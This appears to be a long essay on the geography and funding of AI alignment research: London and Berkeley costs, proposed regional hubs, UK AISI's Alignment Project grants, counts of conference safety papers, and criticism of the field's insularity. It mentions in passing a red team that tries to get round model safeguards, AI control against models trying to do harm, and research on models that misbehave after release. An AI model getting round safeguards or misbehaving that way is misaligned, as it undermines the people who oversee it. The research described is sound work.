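Housing is the larger expense. The average private rent in London was about £2,250 a month in 2025, three-quarters of the roughly £3,000 a month that a postdoctoral researcher earning £45,000 takes home. The AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000. Someone earning that much takes home about £7,400 a month and would spend 30% of it on the same rent. London is hard to afford for a family with one academic salary, much as Berkeley is.

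### Two moves in opposite directions

Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the institute's red team, which tries to get round the safeguards on AI models. After studying at Harvard, he chose the job over one at a San Francisco technology company. The New York Times reports that many of his colleagues turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

Irving, who had become the institute's chief scientist, moved back to the Bay Area in 2026 for family reasons. In *Reflections on AISI*, where he announced the move, he called the institute his favourite job to date and said he planned to stay on as an adviser. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people.

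Irving moved to California for family reasons, so his move doesn't show that London is a worse place for research. Similar reasons could just as easily keep an equally senior British researcher in London. With two centres, more people can live near both their relatives and their colleagues, but someone whose parents live in Lisbon or Denver still has to choose between family and colleagues.

The AI Security Institute announced in May 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco, close to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of its staff are in London, however, and its job board shows that its recent openings for research directors and for someone to lead alignment work on the risks of AI agents are there too. A specialist in Edinburgh with children at school there would have to move or travel a long way to take one of these jobs.

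A second centre in London makes the most difference to researchers who already live within reach of it and to those who are willing to relocate but can't enter or settle in the United States. It doesn't help people who live elsewhere and cannot move.

### Offices in Seattle and Montreal

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes opening shared offices in cities that have many technology workers but no AI safety hub. It names Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. Each office would be open to independent researchers, academics, students, new organisations and people working remotely for employers elsewhere. It would also run events where people considering a career change could meet those already in the field.

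The proposal is mainly for mid-career people. An engineer in Seattle could get to know the field after work and then join a local organisation or start one. But an office doesn't provide a salary, and many employers still require or strongly prefer relocation. Until there are local employers, the engineer would need a remote job or a grant.

A professor in Seattle already has a salary and somewhere to work but lacks colleagues who know about alignment. A local office could provide some, and they could recommend the professor's work to people elsewhere. They would know less than Berkeley residents about what is happening inside the leading companies, unless some of them worked at those companies or visited often.

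The second argument is that more centres would produce more varied ideas. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points to differences in priorities between British and Bay Area researchers, which it says have led to useful debate. It offers this as an observation, without measuring it, and government funding may explain some of the difference. Irving also complains of groupthink and a narrow range of strategies, but he is describing safety teams inside AI companies, and he proposes more independent organisations as the remedy. He is starting his own in the Bay Area, so he evidently doesn't think such organisations have to be far from the companies.

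Six of the seven suggested cities are in the United States. Offices there would help Americans who can't leave home and do almost nothing for a researcher who can't get an American visa. Montreal, the seventh, would be more useful to that researcher, subject to Canadian immigration rules.

### Four objections

The proposal lists four objections to creating more hubs, one of which is that anyone able to run a hub well could be doing something else valuable. James Fox posted an advertisement for a full-time chief executive of LISA at £95,000 to £125,000 a year, with possibly more for an exceptional candidate. People who can earn that much could often run a research organisation instead.

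Suppose an office in Seattle leads ten academics to spend half their time on alignment. They add the work of five full-time researchers, which easily justifies one full-time organiser. But if they get half as much done per hour as an established researcher, and half of them would have done the same work anyway, they add the work of only 1.25 researchers. The organiser's time then cancels most of the gain, and starting with an organiser who works one day a week would be wiser.

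The next objection is that nobody wants to join an empty office or pay for one. *Interested in working from a new Boston AI safety hub* tries to deal with this for a proposed hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by asking people to register their interest before the organisers decide whether to lease the space. Filling in a form commits nobody to anything, so the replies may overstate demand. A small deposit or a weekly meeting in a room borrowed from a university would be a better test. One commenter on the general proposal thought that a Boston hub was long overdue but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum.

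The cost of a hub depends heavily on the size of its office. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a grant to LISA of £1,268,000 in March 2025 and a separate grant of £563,600. The larger grant would have paid the stipends of about 85 MATS fellows. But LISA houses whole organisations and several training programmes, and a new hub could start with much less. Ten desks at an assumed £400 a month each would cost £48,000 a year. AI safety is not generally short of money, according to the proposal, but a hub that relies on one funder could close if that funder changed its priorities.

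The last objection is that new hubs could weaken the existing ones by drawing people away or giving them a reason not to move there. The size of this loss is uncertain because the evidence on agglomeration effects is mixed. In the hopeful version of the example, the office adds five researchers' worth of work. If each person who stayed in Seattle would have got 15% more done in Berkeley, the office would have to keep 34 people from moving before it became a net loss. In the pessimistic version, after subtracting a full-time organiser, two people would be enough.

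A new hub therefore does best when it recruits people who would never have moved. Organisers could choose a city and a timetable that suit them. Holding the main discussions on weekday evenings may suit young programmers who are deciding whether to go to Berkeley, but exclude parents who live nearby. Lunchtime meetings close to a university would be easier for its professors to attend.

### What happened in Lisbon

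The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub was not from the city but saw that Portugal had little organised work on AI safety. Local people helped set up the hub, which then attracted "quite significant" interest, the founder says in *AI safety hub free agency*. Many of those who came forward had apparently already wanted to get involved and "just needed somewhere to go". The founder of a similar hub in Singapore was also a foreigner who found a local partner.

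This is encouraging evidence on the shortage of initial users, since people who had gone unnoticed turned up once the hub existed. It also suggests that an organiser doesn't need years of local connections. But the founder was recommending that others copy the model, and gave no figures for membership, costs or research. Interest may have come mostly from students, who would have been freer to move than a professor with a family.

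A professor in Lisbon can attend a nearby hub after teaching in the morning and go home the same evening, even if the hub never becomes a major research centre. Travelling to London would require a flight, and a longer stay might also require a visa.

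## Alignment research done from one's own university

A professor who lives far from any hub can still work on alignment if she has funding for her time and an expert to discuss her ideas with. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run since 2025, offers both. It gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers in any country, who spend the money where they already work.

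### A grant instead of a move

The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and government bodies in Canada and Australia also support it.

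People new to alignment could apply to the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, solving alignment will take experts from many fields who may never have thought about it. First-round applicants described their research problem and their plan in two statements of up to 500 words each, and justified the budget in up to 200 more. A busy professor could write that in a few days.

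According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fund is open to applicants of any nationality at universities, nonprofits and companies in any country, subject to legal and financial checks. Grant holders don't have to visit London, and they typically have a monthly call with a research sponsor, an alignment expert at the institute. Grants can cover equipment, travel and salaries, including pay for part-time work on the project.

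These terms would suit the mathematics professor in Lille much better than a fellowship in Berkeley. Suppose she spent a day a week on alignment for two years, which would cost her university £16,000 a year. A postdoctoral researcher to work with her might cost £55,000 a year, and a few short trips £4,000 a year. The two-year total of £150,000 is well within the fund's range. She would keep her chair, her doctoral students and her home, though her university would have to reduce her teaching. The institute preferred projects to start soon after the November decision but was willing to consider a start the following March.

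Grant holders also get help besides money. DIGIT reported at the launch that the fund had up to £5 million in cloud computing credits to give away. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists further credits for querying commercial models, and an expert "to bounce ideas off throughout the project". The expert may be more useful than the computing to somebody whose department has no other alignment researcher.

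Some rules favour people with secure jobs at rich universities. The lead applicant needs an employment contract that lasts as long as the grant, so a postdoctoral researcher with one year left cannot lead a two-year project. Most doctoral students can take part only as collaborators. Independent researchers can apply, and the institute may find an organisation to manage the grant for them. The fund pays monthly in arrears, so a university that spends £20,000 a month on a project must cover that much itself before the first payment arrives. That could be a serious problem for a poorer university, although the institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

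The grant also ends if its holder moves to another university. This is unusual in a field whose programmes mostly reward people for moving, and it could trap a holder whose partner finds work in another city halfway through the grant.

Another term to check is the freedom to publish, which the institute decides case by case, depending on which coalition member provides the money. American professors have an extra reason to ask, because they could lose the fundamental research exemption from export controls if they accept limits on publication.

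### Sixty projects in eight countries

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. That rate is similar to those of the more selective fellowships, but more than half of the shortlisted applications were funded.

Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. The other 700 or so got no individual feedback. For a lecturer in Dhaka with no colleagues in the field, a few sentences on why the fund rejected the proposal might have been the most useful thing it could offer. Writing 700 short comments at 15 minutes each would have taken one person about 175 hours, or a little over a month of work.

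The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the 60 projects are in eight countries, without naming them. Applicants from at least 34 countries therefore received no funding. This doesn't prove bias, since some of those countries may have sent only one or two applications, but the fund did not spread its money very widely even though it was open to the whole world.

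The recipients whose workplaces are public include people a long way from Berkeley and London:

| Recipients | Where they work | What they are studying |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse School of Economics, and Northwestern University near Chicago | How to design dealings between people and AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta | How to estimate the risk of very rare failures |
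| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto | How models learn, using simulated physics data |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Yale and MIT | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford | A training method with more predictable results |
| LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | Montreal | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect |

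TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced a grant to Smolin and Dworczak, two economists on different continents. The fund also supports researchers at Stanford, which is in the Bay Area, so some recipients could already reach Berkeley without moving.

Jiang's project is a good example of what an outsider can contribute. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. A company that tests it on 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would see about 100. Statisticians have standard tools for estimating such rare events, and Jiang can apply them from Edmonton as well as from Berkeley. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that researchers who evaluate language models make too little use of these tools.

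Kahn's idea also comes from another discipline. It is hard to tell whether a model has learned the real structure behind its data when nobody knows what that structure is. Physicists who simulate particle collisions write the rules that generate the data, so they can check what the model has learned.

Jiang and Kahn hold two of four Canadian grants, each worth $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The other two went to Linglong Kong at Alberta and Zhijing Jin at Toronto. Kong is studying whether corrective training can reliably fix a model that starts misbehaving after release, and Jin is using game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI systems work together. The grants include computing and expert support, so the Canadian branch of the scheme has the same main features as the British one.

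It is too early to say how much these projects will achieve. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), came out in September and credits the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It cites work that OpenAI and Anthropic posted on their research blogs in March and May, so outsiders can build on a company's results within months when the company publishes them. The researchers also used AI, under their supervision, to generate ideas and run experiments, which could help a professor who has good ideas but no engineers to test them.

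### Who writes the safety papers

Most academics who publish on AI safety have no grant from the Alignment Project, and many seem to have no connection to the field's usual organisations. A 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019, excluding this December's NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

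A search of the safety papers in the count found links to listed safety organisations, training programmes or funders in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 that could be checked from 2026. The dedicated organisations are publishing far more than they used to, but other researchers' output has grown much faster. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, though the 2026 figure is much firmer. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%.

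The count doesn't record cities, so a paper without a listed organisation may still have come from the Bay Area. A Stanford professor with no listed funder counts as an outsider, and a MATS fellow working remotely from Lagos counts as part of the established field. MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). None of these is solely a Bay Area organisation, although papers were credited more generously to Mila than to companies.

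The count also understates what the Bay Area produces, because it leaves out preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, where much of the dedicated field's work appears. Only 9 of the safety papers are about AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to, and only 27 are about agent foundations, MIRI's traditional subject. Another 657 are about interpretability, and 584 are about attacking models or finding their weak points. Some of those 584 would count as ordinary computer security rather than alignment.

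So academics can evidently do safety research that passes peer review without belonging to the established field. But the number of papers doesn't measure their influence, and 800 papers will do little to change how anyone trains a model if nobody at an AI company or a Berkeley nonprofit reads them.

### The charge of insularity

In its article criticising the field's insularity, Transformer argues that AI safety researchers have cut themselves off from that outside work. They have their own training programmes, funders and websites, and can build a career without dealing with a university. When funders and researchers also share a few buildings and often their homes, they may mistake agreement within the group for evidence that an idea is right. Transformer is itself close to the field, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

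University researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. If they are right, the field is wasting effort it could avoid by talking to professors who know those methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

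The article also mentions the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site that people can join only after earning the trust of existing members. Working on alignment for a living is not enough. An academic can earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong, but she may not know this, or may not want to spend her evenings there.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning venues. In a 2023 post, he listed the answers he tended to hear: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

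The answer about colleagues is the most worrying, because people who talk only to their colleagues can't know whom they are missing. Not knowing how to write a machine learning paper is easier to fix, since an academic co-author could help. The list is also three years old, and MATS now leads more conference papers than any other tracked organisation, which suggests that at least part of the field has changed its habits.

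Researchers quoted in the article defend those habits mainly because they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that people have usually seen the important papers online before a conference begins. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend that time writing.

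These are good reasons to post results early, but not to avoid academic criticism. A researcher can post a preprint and submit it to a conference the same week. Formatting the paper and replying to reviewers takes perhaps a week or two of extra work, but the reviewers are independent experts who may find a mistake.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, gives a different defence. He says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet "a random person from the internet". This is a sensible way to save time, but it disadvantages anyone who has had no chance to meet him. A professor is easier to assess than most strangers because she has a public record of papers and former students, though employers in alignment give such credentials little weight.

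Academics have also kept their distance. Krueger says that until recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Some of the field's isolation therefore began with academics' reluctance to engage with it, and a professor who now takes an interest may have to justify it to her own department too.

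### What can reach her by internet

An academic who gets past these suspicions still works without some of the things that researchers in Berkeley have nearby. Many of them can reach her at home:

| What she lacks | What somebody could provide remotely | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud credits | The largest training runs |
| Use of released commercial models | Credits for querying them | Seeing the computations inside them |
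| Use of unreleased models | Monitored access after vetting | Security, and government restrictions |
| Early drafts | A link to the document | Authors have to think of inviting her |
| Informal feedback | Regular calls with someone in the field | Chance conversations |

Access to computing and released models depends mostly on money. Besides the Alignment Project's credits, OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programs that let outside researchers query their models for free. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 per project. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 100 million tokens, twice the amount in an example from Ireri and colleagues' paper on testing models in Africa.

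Interpretability researchers need to see what happens inside a model, and querying it shows only its outputs. They can look inside models whose weights anyone can download, but the largest ones need more hardware than most departments own. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open models on its own computers and lets researchers elsewhere experiment on the models' inner workings.

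Unreleased models are harder to get. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the June 2026 announcement of Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, expects companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods. Companies may refuse to share these models with any outside group that hasn't invested heavily in security, and sometimes they will be unable to share them because a government also has a say. Resolution plans to be large so that many projects can share the cost of good security. A group of universities could similarly share the cost of one secure facility and one vetting team.

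Joining a company may not solve the problem either. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. But access varies within the companies, and Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics.

To get drafts and feedback, the professor mainly needs more people in the field to know her. A monthly call with a sponsor connects her with only one person, but the sponsor could introduce her to five others working on related problems and ask them to send her their drafts. These introductions would probably help her more than a second monthly call.

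Remote mentoring programmes give beginners similar contact. SPAR, one of the best known, matches mentors with people who want to try AI safety research, for about three months of part-time work online. Projects take anywhere from a few hours a week to nearly full time, so students and people with jobs can take part. Teams typically finish with a paper, a blog post or some software, and SPAR is among the programmes credited with papers in the conference count.

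No published study seems to compare SPAR's participants with similar applicants it rejected, so nobody can say how much of the participants' later success is due to the programme. The same is true of most fellowships, including those that bring people to Berkeley.

The professor in Lille could spare a few hours a week in term time. But a programme for beginners would use little of what she already knows, and she might be more useful as a mentor once she understands the field. If she took on three remote students each year, she would be doing something she has done for decades, and she would get to know people in the field.

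### The organisers who moved to Berkeley

Resolution is a spin-off from the team that ran the Alignment Project. Its founders include Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute, along with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. The Alignment Project paid for research at universities in several countries, but Resolution's founders chose to base it largely in person in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

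The founders argue that science moves fastest when very talented people talk regularly in the same building. Different theories of alignment may each supply what another lacks. For example, one might reveal when in training to intervene, and another what to aim for. The founders fear that separate organisations which exchange ideas every six months will have very few chances to combine them if AI far more capable than people arrives within a few years.

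Over three years, an exchange every six months gives two groups 6 chances to learn from each other. A monthly call gives them 36, and a weekly call about 150. Daily contact in one building gives them even more, and the studies of remote teams suggest that early ideas develop better in person. But much of the improvement over six-monthly contact comes from talking more often, which people can do from Toulouse. The founders' main example is their own experience of combining ideas between the institute and Timaeus, which they did while still working for separate organisations.

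Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. It also accepts that some alignment problems are best studied at universities. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment. An academic unwilling to give up tenure could still use what Resolution publishes, and might be able to collaborate on a problem that its staff have no time for.

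She would find it harder to get long-term funding. In February 2026 the British government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August the institute was saying, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Projects last 6 to 24 months, so the longest grants from the first round will run out around early 2028. A tenured professor can continue her research without a grant, at least in the time she has left after teaching. The postdoctoral researcher she hired will need another job, quite possibly in Berkeley, and will start looking several months before the money ends.
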